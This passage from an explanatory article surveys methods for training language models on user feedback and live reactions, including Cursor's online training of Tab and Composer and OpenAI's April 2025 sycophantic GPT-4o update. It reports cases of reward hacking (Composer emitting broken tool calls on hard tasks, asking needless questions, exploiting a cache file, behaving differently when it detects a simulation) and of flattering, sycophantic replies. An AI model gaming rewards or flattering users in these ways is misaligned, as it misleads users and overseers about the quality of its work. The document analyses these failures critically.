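Even selecting replies that users complained about may matter less than it seems. The rejected replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the chosen ones from a newer model, so training could raise scores by moving the model further from the older models' style. Wang and colleagues also ran DRIFT on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had picked the rejected replies without any user complaints. Trained on that data, the larger model scored 59.27 on WildBench, slightly higher than when trained on user complaints. Using randomly selected WildChat replies as the rejected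 ones would show how much the complaints contribute.

DRIFT also does not check that a new reply is better than the old one. DRIFT proves that training keeps receiving a useful signal, but the proof assumes that the chosen reply is clearly better often enough. With the smaller Qwen model, scores peaked in the fourth round and then fell by about a point. Gemma 3 12B started at 60.77 on WildBench, gained about one point in the first round, and lost nearly all of that gain in the second.

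### Rewriting for a particular user

Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They trained Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. Both use a list of up to five points describing the user's preferences, drawn from earlier messages.

In the first approach, guided rewriting, DPO trains the model to prefer the complaint-based rewrite to the original reply. The user's description goes into the prompt for both replies to teach the model to connect preferences with kinds of answer. In the second, the model writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model scores them using the description. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form the training pair. This ranking doesn't need a complaint about that request, so it can use conversations in which the user said nothing about the answer.

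To find out whether complaints helped, Jin and colleagues also trained on rewrites that the model made without access to the old reply or the complaint. To check the effect of user descriptions, they trained a version whose reward model had none. They tested the resulting models on held-out conversations from 100 WildChat users, with OpenAI's o3 judging whether each user would prefer the model's reply to ChatGPT's original. Arena-Hard, in the last column, is a set of 500 mainly technical requests.

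| Training | Users' conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Reward model without descriptions | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Reward model with descriptions | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

The complaints added 5.7 points on the users' own conversations. They added only half a point on AlpacaEval, which fits the DRIFT result. Complaints may teach a model more about what particular users want than about how to answer standard test questions. A reward model without the descriptions reached 77.0 per cent on AlpacaEval, so information about users contributed almost nothing to the 77.9 per cent score.

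Putting the description in the prompt at test time as well raised the guided-rewrite model's score on users' conversations to 54.9 per cent, mainly because its replies matched users' tastes better. Its score for following instructions fell slightly. Ten people each compared replies for 50 conversation turns, and they preferred this method's replies to the original Llama model's 72.6 per cent of the time.

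Jin and colleagues removed rewrites that scored lower than the original on Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model. They also dropped pairs in which the rejected reply was very short or scored very low, or in which the two scores were far apart, because these pairs often came from unclear requests. They report that rewriting improved results by 23.4 points on users' conversations and 17.7 on standard tests with the filter, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 without it. Much of the benefit therefore depended on the reward model's scores as well as the users' reactions.

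Another weakness of the training data is that a user's complaint may not apply to the reply it follows. To avoid training a Llama model on GPT output, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones written by Llama. A user who wrote "i said 2000 + word" was complaining about the length of ChatGPT's essay, but Llama's essay may have been long enough. The rewriting model would then be correcting a fault that wasn't there. A filter based on overall quality can reject a bad rewrite, but it doesn't check whether the complaint applied to Llama's reply.

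Jin and colleagues had no suitable conversations for reasoning, so they simulated some. They took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems from a collection in which human annotators had marked each step as right or wrong. A simulated user wrote something like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", without correcting it, and the model rewrote the solution. Training on the resulting pairs raised average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent.

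This result shows that a model can benefit from being told where its mistake is, but not that ordinary users can provide that information. The simulated users always pointed to the first error that expert annotators had found, whereas a student may object to a correct step or miss the wrong one. The only comparison was with the original model, so rewriting without hints might have produced part of the gain.

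Training on conversations from 1,268 people produced better results than training on an equally large set from ten people. DPO, which uses both the chosen and rejected replies, worked better than training the model to imitate the chosen replies alone.

### Comparing probabilities before and after the complaint

Rewriting produces a whole new reply, and DPO then compares two texts that may differ in many ways. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this by using the complaint to evaluate the original reply token by token. Their method, hindsight self-distillation, starts with the conversation up to the user's request, the model's reply and the follow-up message. It then takes four steps:

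1. Calculate how likely the model was to write each token of the reply, given the conversation and the tokens before it.
2. Add the follow-up message to the prompt as a future user message that should guide the answer, and recalculate the probabilities for the same tokens.
3. Take the log of the new probability divided by the old one. This is the token's advantage.
4. Adjust the weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, without the follow-up message in the prompt.

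As a formula, the advantage of token *i* is

A_i = log(P(token *i* | conversation, follow-up, earlier tokens) / P(token *i* | conversation, earlier tokens))

The table applies this to the first three tokens of "YES, water is wet", with invented probabilities.

| Token | Before the complaint | After the complaint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.50 | 0.80 | log(1.6) = +0.47 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.06 | log(0.1) = −2.30 |
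| water | 0.70 | 0.70 | log(1) = 0 |

The comma receives most of the penalty because it commits the model to saying more. After the comma, "water" is a natural continuation with or without the complaint, so its advantage is zero. Training makes the comma less likely after "YES" in such a conversation, which leaves more probability for ending the reply there.

The method doesn't need a detector, a reward model or a rewritten reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that advantages were close to zero when the user's next message was irrelevant, such as "What is 27*4?" after a request for an email. Sometimes they were slightly positive, as if a change of subject were weak approval. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, informal words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative advantages.

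In this example, the advantage for "YES" is positive even though the user objected only to the extra words. Training could therefore make a wrong answer more likely if the user complained only about its format. The advantages depend on how the model interprets the complaint, and no one checks that interpretation.

### Results on 14,000 conversations

For the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used the conversations in WildFeedback but not its summaries or rewrites. They removed conversations without a follow-up message, which left about 14,000 conversations and 50,000 follow-up messages. They also trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations to see whether the selection mattered. For another comparison, they trained a model to imitate the assistant's replies in WildFeedback.

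In the table below, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. The Arena-Hard figures come from the test's newer version and cover only its mathematics and coding requests. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, before | Selected chats | Random chats | Qwen3-4B, before | Selected chats | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 | 18.9 |
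| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 | 73.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 51.2 |

The larger model improved on every test, including creative writing, where its score rose from 13.7 to 16.2. The smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model can reliably interpret follow-up messages. Two 7-billion-parameter Olmo models gained only 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval. Many of the differences are around a point or less, so some could be due to chance.

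Training on random conversations still improved instruction following but slightly reduced the larger model's score on mathematics and coding. The method can therefore tolerate unselected data, but it benefits from a detector that finds conversations with feedback.

Imitation lowered the scores of the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on every test. It had helped the base models that Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained, but Qwen3-4B was already a capable assistant. Many of the replies it imitated had annoyed the users who received them, and some came from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. This result shows that hindsight self-distillation does more than expose the model to more chats. It doesn't show whether the method is better than KTO or rewriting, because Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test those on the same conversations.

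### What hindsight self-distillation maximises

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect the method to work. They show that, under idealised assumptions, the average advantage of a whole reply equals

R − log Z

where R is the user's hidden reward, meaning how good the reply is for that user, and Z is a normalising term. On this basis, they say that the method can be interpreted as implicitly maximising the hidden reward. They call the assumptions "clearly idealized", but the difficulties go beyond simplification.

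One assumption is that users tend to choose the follow-up message that is most rewarding for them. Another is that adding the message to the prompt changes the model's probabilities as Bayes' rule would, by favouring replies that make the message more likely. But a complaint is most likely after the reply that caused it. Suppose the model writes "YES, water is wet" 60 per cent of the time and "YES" 40 per cent of the time. Users complain about extra words after 30 per cent of the long replies and 1 per cent of the short ones. Given a complaint, Bayes' rule puts the probability of the long reply at

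0.60 × 0.30 / (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.01) = 0.98

A model that followed Bayes' rule would therefore make the long reply more likely, and training would reinforce what the user disliked. In practice, the method works because the model treats the complaint as an instruction for writing a better reply. The prompt encourages this, but the proof assumes something different.

Another problem is that the normalising term Z depends on the reply, so a reply that increases R − log Z doesn't necessarily increase R. If a better reply makes every possible follow-up message one point more rewarding for the user, R and log Z both rise by one, and the average advantage stays the same.

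Under the assumptions, the average advantage measures how much a reply changes what the user is likely to write next. Suppose there are only two possible follow-up messages, and users normally complain 10 per cent of the time. A reply that draws complaints 90 per cent of the time would get an average advantage of 1.76, while one that draws them only 1 per cent of the time would get 0.07. Training would favour the reply that draws more complaints, because it changes the user's likely response more.

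None of this undermines the experimental results, since the actual model doesn't behave as the proof assumes. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the method will serve users in untested settings. Even a valid proof would only show that the method gives users what they want, which may include flattery or an unsafe answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to manipulate the model, and suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the follow-up message.

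### Matching the method to the log

The choice of method depends first on what the log contains. If it has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, KTO can use them directly, but guided rewriting and hindsight self-distillation need written complaints. With written complaints, all the methods are possible. Rewriting takes the most computation per complaint, since a model has to generate a new reply and ideally another model checks it. Hindsight self-distillation only calculates probabilities for an existing reply, so it suits very large logs. For a small log, careful rewrites, some of them reviewed by people, may be worth the extra work.

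Noise affects the methods differently. When a detector mistakes an innocent follow-up question for a complaint, KTO treats a good reply as bad. Rewriting does less harm if the new reply is also good, and a quality filter can remove the new reply if it is worse. Hindsight self-distillation doesn't need a label from a detector, but if the model misreads the user's message, training will penalize the wrong words. For data that already comes in pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when there is little noise or contradiction, and KTO to do better when there is a lot.

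Contradictory preferences are a separate problem. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that when most people prefer one reply and a minority prefers another, DPO can in the worst case make the minority's choice more likely, while KTO with equal weights moves towards the majority's choice. Following the majority is useful if the minority is mistaken, but not if the minority are beginners who need a simpler explanation. User descriptions like those in RLHI can keep such preferences apart, provided the log shows which conversations belong to the same person.

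Old logs are a problem for every method, because a newer model may no longer make the mistakes that users complained about. DPO doesn't adjust for this by itself. At the start of training, r is zero for every reply, so a rejected reply that the current model would almost never write counts as much as one it writes often. Hindsight self-distillation also loses accuracy on another model's replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues could not correct for the difference because they didn't have the original models' probabilities.

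A developer can reduce the problem by having the current model answer the logged requests again and keeping only the complaints that still apply. An LLM judge could do most of this checking, with people reviewing a sample. This check would have caught cases in which Llama's new essay was already long enough. To find faults that only the newest model has, the developer needs new conversations. Some systems collect these and update the model while people are using it.

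## Updating a model while people are using it

In live training, the developer serves one version of the model, records how users react to it and turns their reactions into rewards. The developer then adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely, tests the new version and deploys it if the tests show no serious decline. The cycle repeats with users' reactions to the new version, including any faults the update introduced.

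The company behind the code editor Cursor has run this cycle on two models: Tab, which suggests edits as a programmer types, and Composer, a coding agent. SpaceX acquired the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the editor became Grok Build that November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

Developers mostly train coding agents in simulated environments, where a program can check whether the code works. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a user's computer is much easier to simulate than the user. Live training avoids this problem by using real people.

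### Fresh data and large batches

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, train Tab with a policy gradient. The model chooses its outputs partly at random, so it tries different things, and each output gets a reward. To find out how to change the weights, the developer averages this quantity over the model's outputs:

reward × gradient of log P(output | situation)

The gradient is the direction in which changing the weights makes that output more likely. The update moves the weights in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

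The calculation is correct only if the outputs come from the model being updated. Suppose users complain that a model's replies are too long, and one update shortens them to the right length. If the developer trains on the same complaints again, the replies will get even shorter, although nobody has complained about the new ones. On-policy data prevents this because the complaints stop once the fault is gone. A developer can reweight old data to match the new model's outputs, but as with search clicks, a few heavily weighted reactions could then distort the result.

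Fresh reactions are still noisy, since a programmer may reject a good suggestion after changing their mind. Suppose programmers accept one kind of suggestion 31 per cent of the time and another kind 30 per cent. With 100 suggestions of each kind, chance typically shifts the measured difference by about 6.5 points, far more than the true difference of one point. With 100,000 of each, it shifts the measured difference by about 0.2 points. Halving the noise takes four times as many reactions, so live training needs large batches.

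In live training, the model also gets only one attempt at each request. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that a simulation can run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. If 14 of 16 succeed, the two failures are clearly worse than what the model usually does. A single failure with a real user could mean that the model did badly or that the task was very hard.

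Failed experiments also do more harm when a real user is waiting for the result. Federico Cassano, who led research on the second version of Composer, says in the same interview that a model has to be good before live training can start, because people won't use a bad one and so won't react to it. Cursor therefore starts in simulation, where it teaches Composer to reason and use tools. Cassano also calls live training inefficient, because the processors sit idle for long periods while fresh data comes in.

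### When a suggestion is worth showing

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. If it shows a suggestion, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't predict what the programmer will do next, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing.

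One solution is to filter the suggestions. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot used a small statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion when the model's score was below 15 per cent. Jackson and colleagues instead trained Tab itself to withhold some suggestions, using the users' decisions as rewards.

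They illustrate the idea with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance therefore has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 per cent chance has an expected reward of −0.15. Making no suggestion has a reward of 0, so the model gets the highest expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. A developer who wanted a threshold of 10 per cent could use rewards of 0.9 and −0.1. Tab doesn't need a separate model to estimate the chance of acceptance, because it learns from the rewards which suggestions to withhold. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes account of the size of the suggestion and further edits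 elsewhere in the code.

Deploying a version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28 per cent higher. Jackson and colleagues don't give the accept rates, but if programmers accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of 790 from the new one, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Programmers thus accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore, which is what the reward was designed to achieve. The figures don't show whether the accepted code was better.

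### A new version of Composer every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor described a training cycle for its Composer model that takes about five hours. Software in the editor records what users do, and each cycle turns billions of tokens of their interactions into rewards. After updating the weights, Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. Users can get several new versions in a day. Because the cycle is short, the data is fully or almost fully on-policy.

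Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. It ran them on users of Auto, a setting in the editor, and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

The improvements in users' reactions are small, though small gains can add up over many cycles. If 10 per cent of replies had drawn a dissatisfied follow-up before, a fall of 3.13 per cent would mean about three fewer such follow-ups per thousand replies. The figures are the company's own, and it published neither the number of users nor the margins of error. Part of the drop in complaints may come from faster replies. Because Composer trains on users' reactions, better reactions show that the training worked as intended, but they are weaker evidence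 that the code improved.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Reward hacking is a particular risk in live training because the model can exploit a mistake at any step from logging a user's action to calculating the reward. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases with Composer.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples never received a negative reward. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

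Suppose that success earns 1 and failure −1, and that the model succeeds at some hard kind of task 20 per cent of the time. A real attempt then earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average. A broken call that is discarded has no effect on training, so it in effect earns 0. Training therefore makes real attempts less likely on these tasks, and broken calls become more likely as a result. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this example a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the average of −0.6 for a real attempt.

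In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Tab has a similar safe option, since silence earns 0, but its designers want it to stay silent when a suggestion would probably fail. They also want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in Composer's reward function, which Jackson and colleagues don't explain, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, the share of replies containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

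Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes it harder for a model to get away with cheating. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done will object, so each attempt alerts developers to a problem they can fix.

Their own examples support this only partly. In the first, users would have noticed that the agent wasn't doing its job, but the fault was discarding the cases they would have complained about. In the second, Cursor's monitoring caught the problem, and engineers had to repair the reward before training could correct the behaviour. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads by definition to a better model. That is true, but both hacks arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

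Developers can catch cheating in simulations too. In one kind of exercise described in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model has to rebuild a feature removed from a program. It once recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file, and Cursor found this with monitoring tools. Live training does have one clear advantage, which is that real use doesn't give the model cues that it is in a simulation. Cassano says that the model can sometimes detect a simulated environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward there.

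Users can only report what they notice. A programmer will see at once that an agent has asked a question instead of editing a file, but may take months to discover that the agent weakened a security check. A model that learned to manipulate people into approving its work might draw no complaints.

### Learning a picture game from the players

Cursor's experiments change many things at once and depend on private data. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) ran a slower, public version of the cycle with a method called ReSpect. They paid people online to play a game with a model. Both players see the same ten tangrams, abstract shapes that one person might call a bat and another a spaceship. Only the human knows which three to five are the targets. The human describes them in writing, and the model selects or deselects shapes. The pair wins if exactly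 the targets are selected within 20 turns.

The model was IDEFICS2-8B, an open model that handles both text and images. The researchers first trained it on 25 games between humans, after which it won 31 per cent of its games. After each round of games, the original IDEFICS2-8B read every move with the player's next message and classified that message as positive or negative feedback. Its prompt mentioned clues such as "no" and "undo" for negative feedback, and "good" or moving on to the next step for positive feedback. It had no access to the right answers or the result of the game.

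A model that plays badly can still recognise whether the player approves, because this is easier than playing well. Anyone who overhears "no, undo that" can tell that the last move was wrong, even without seeing the shapes. When the model classified a message as positive, human annotators judged the player to have been satisfied or neutral more than 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers then fine-tuned the playing model on the moves from all rounds so far that had received positive feedback, and used the new version in about 330 more games. Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31 to 82 per cent, and the average length of a game fell from 8.9 turns to 6.7. The share of the model's moves that exactly matched those of a human given the same instruction rose from 31 to 53 per cent. The win rate could be higher than the match rate because players had several turns to correct the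 model.

The improvement came from training the model, not from players learning how to talk to it. To check this, Chen and colleagues brought back the original version during the last round and assigned players to the two versions at random. The original won 33 per cent of its games, almost the same as at the start.

Progress stalled in the fourth and fifth rounds, perhaps because settings chosen for a small amount of data no longer suited a larger amount. When the researchers branched off after the third round and let training adjust more of the model, performance kept improving.

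Over the first three rounds, training only on positively received moves worked better than also training on negatively received ones, whether through a policy gradient or KTO. There are 1,023 ways to select one or more of ten shapes, and a "no" rules out just one of them without showing which is right. One KTO version got worse in the second and third rounds and began to write impossible commands such as "Deselect select".

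Hancock and colleagues had found the opposite in 2019, when their small-talk bot got worse after training on its own well-received replies. The tangram game is unusually well suited to learning from approval because the player knows the right answer and has to keep correcting the model to win. When the player moves on, the model's move was nearly always right. A chatbot's users often don't know the right answer, so their moving on is weaker evidence that the reply was right.

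The game is also narrow. Chen and colleagues expect that their models got no better at anything else and probably lost some general ability. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) checks its agents for this loss with seven general tests, because people also use work assistants for everyday conversation.

### Scores and written hints

ReSpect labels each message only as positive or negative, so it loses the explanation in a complaint. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps both the label and the explanation. It uses OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a person's own computer and gets its replies from a model on a server. The server treats what happens after a reply, such as the user's next message or an error from a program, as evidence about that reply.

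A separate LLM judge gives the reply a score of 1, 0 or −1. If the next message contains a useful correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also writes a short hint. A message like "Thanks, looks good" produces only a score. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards those it has with the hint in its prompt. Hindsight self-distillation, by Kleine Buening and colleagues, works similarly but uses the user's own message instead of a hint.

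A bad hint can push the model towards text it would rarely write, which makes training unstable. So the judge writes three hints, and the system picks the one that changes the model's most likely tokens least. The system also limits how much any one token's probability can change the weights. Serving, judging and training run at the same time, so users don't have to wait for an update.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three users played by another language model, Qwen3-32B. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look as if an AI had written them, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them mentioned these preferences in the opening message. The table shows the average number of sessions, over five runs, before the model's first reply met a user's preference three sessions in a row. Mem0 and Cognee are tools that store notes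 about users without changing the model's weights.

| Method | One model for all three users | Separate training for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The model learned much faster from scores and hints together than from either alone. Hints carry more information than scores, but many messages don't contain one. The choice of hint also mattered. In a test with a larger model, picking one at random raised the average from about 12.5 sessions to 16.1, which was slightly worse than using no hints.

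For a single user, however, training was no faster than keeping notes. It was faster only when the three users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the three goals are related, but the shared model also had three people's sessions to learn from. The three users never wanted different things from the same task, so the test did not cover conflicting preferences.

The system updated the model after every 16 samples, far less data than Cursor's billions of tokens per cycle. Small batches can work when users react consistently to features that are easy to detect, as these users did. The teaching assistant, for instance, objected to any grading shorter than 100 tokens. Real people are less predictable, and some will mislead the model on purpose. Wang and colleagues warn that false corrections could poison a model that learns from them directly, and that a model trained on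 one person's use may store private information in its weights.

### Agents that work for hours

In March 2026, Composer usually got a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to do more of their work in the background and return to the user only every few hours. Someone who reacts every ten minutes reacts 48 times in an eight-hour day. If the agent worked alone all day, that person would react only once, so collecting a large batch of reactions would take much longer.

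Frequent updates also make it harder to learn from long tasks. If an agent starts a six-hour job and Cursor deploys a new version five hours later, the user will be reacting to a model that is already out of date. The most recent data would also come mostly from short tasks, since those can finish within one update cycle. Cursor has worked to shorten its cycle, but Cassano expects that it will have to lengthen it as a result.

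A single reward at the end of a task makes it hard to tell which of several hundred steps caused a failure. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Cursor gives the example of an agent that tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and carries on. One such mistake among hundreds of tool calls hardly changes the final reward, so training does little to correct it. For Composer 2.5, Cursor placed a written hint at the point of the mistake, such as a reminder of which tools were available. As in OpenClaw-RL, training moved the model towards the probabilities it had with the hint, but only for that step.

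Another remedy is to score each step as well as the result. Wang and colleagues have a judge score each action by what happened after it, then add that score to the reward for the final outcome. If success earns 1, a step in a successful run gets 2 when the judge approves of it and 0 when it doesn't. Training this way raised the final score from 0.19 to 0.25 on tool-calling tasks and from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks on a graphical screen. These scores came from checks on the tasks, not from users, and running the judge takes extra computing power.

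Step-by-step scoring requires a record of the steps, which the developer may not have. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that the servers used for training usually can't access the environment in which a user's agent works. Developers mostly get back text from real use, such as error messages and descriptions of results. The paper's proposed method starts by having the model use records of its past work to draw lessons that could apply to other tasks.

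Jackson and colleagues expect the rarer reactions to be clearer, since the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. That should hold when the user tests the work thoroughly, but someone who returns to several thousand lines of new code may only read the agent's summary and try one or two features before saying thanks.

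## When users approve of answers that do not serve them

People can sincerely approve of an answer that leaves them worse off. The best-known case is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, for which OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and had since released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For such an update, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model and evaluates the result. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April changes concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things.

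OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, including for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Adding a reward can weaken the effect of an existing one, even if the existing one stays the same. Suppose someone plans to leave their job to sell an untested product. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 for predicted approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply leads by 0.2 on the main reward alone. If the developer adds half of the approval score to the main reward, the frank reply gets 1.00 and the flattering one 1.05. With these invented scores, any weight above 0.4 on approval reverses the order.

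OpenAI ran its usual checks before the launch. The model did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use.

The doubts came from OpenAI's own expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some said the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it hadn't explicitly included sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and none of its launch tests measured it. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and it launched because users' reactions were positive.

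The A/B test was a poor way to answer that question because, as with Cursor's Composer, better reactions could simply mean that the model had learned to get them.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the update "too sycophant-y and annoying".

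### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI published two accounts within days of the rollback. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, dated 2 May, is more detailed and more cautious about the cause.

OpenAI could work out much of what had happened from its own records. It knew that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that the tests and A/B results had looked good, that some testers had been uneasy, and that it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy.

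In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed that the combination had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In some cases memory made the sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

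Semafor gave a simpler account, in which the thumbs buttons seemed to cause the problem. Testing that would have required OpenAI to train the same update without the thumbs reward and compare the two models. Neither account reports such an experiment, the weight of the thumbs reward or the size of the lead in the A/B test. The episode is therefore good evidence that a harmful update can get favourable ratings, but weaker evidence that training on ratings caused the harm.

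### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It didn't promise to stop training on ratings, but it said in its first account that it was revising its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

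OpenAI later trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. It scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, and made the score part of the reward. It explained that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's behaviour less than training does.

In October 2025, OpenAI described new tests, including one for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Its researchers had been studying emotional reliance in April, but the launch process hadn't covered it. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how the chatbot responds to people in distress, and reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. That figure measures the model against OpenAI's own standard, so it is weak evidence of how users fared afterwards.

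### Why agreement gets high ratings

People often ask for advice hoping to hear that they were right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how readily chatbots agree with people and how this affects them. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Eleven language models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time on average.

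The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o set up to either endorse or condemn their behaviour. The table shows the estimated effect of agreement, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

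| Participants' answers | First experiment (804 people) | Second experiment (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Replies that agreed with participants received quality ratings 9 to 15 per cent higher and made participants less willing to repair the relationship. Some participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read one that agreed with them.

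Changing the tone or the stated source of a reply made little difference to these effects. A warm, friendly tone didn't change how participants judged their own behaviour. Participants rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI and not a person, but it swayed them just as much.

Many participants described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They mistook its agreement for an independent opinion, so asking users to rate honesty instead of quality might produce the same bias.

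The quality ratings differ by less than one point out of seven. These differences still matter for training, because a reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons and can pick up a small preference if it is consistent.

The experiments compared agreement with disapproval and included no balanced reply, so they don't show whether people would rate balanced advice lower than flattery. In the live chat, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat whatever the participant had done as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), although nobody had established that these participants had behaved badly. Some of those who became more willing to apologise may therefore have had nothing to apologise for. The first two experiments are better evidence of harm because they used conflicts in which the Reddit community had blamed the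 writer.

### Training on complaints but not praise

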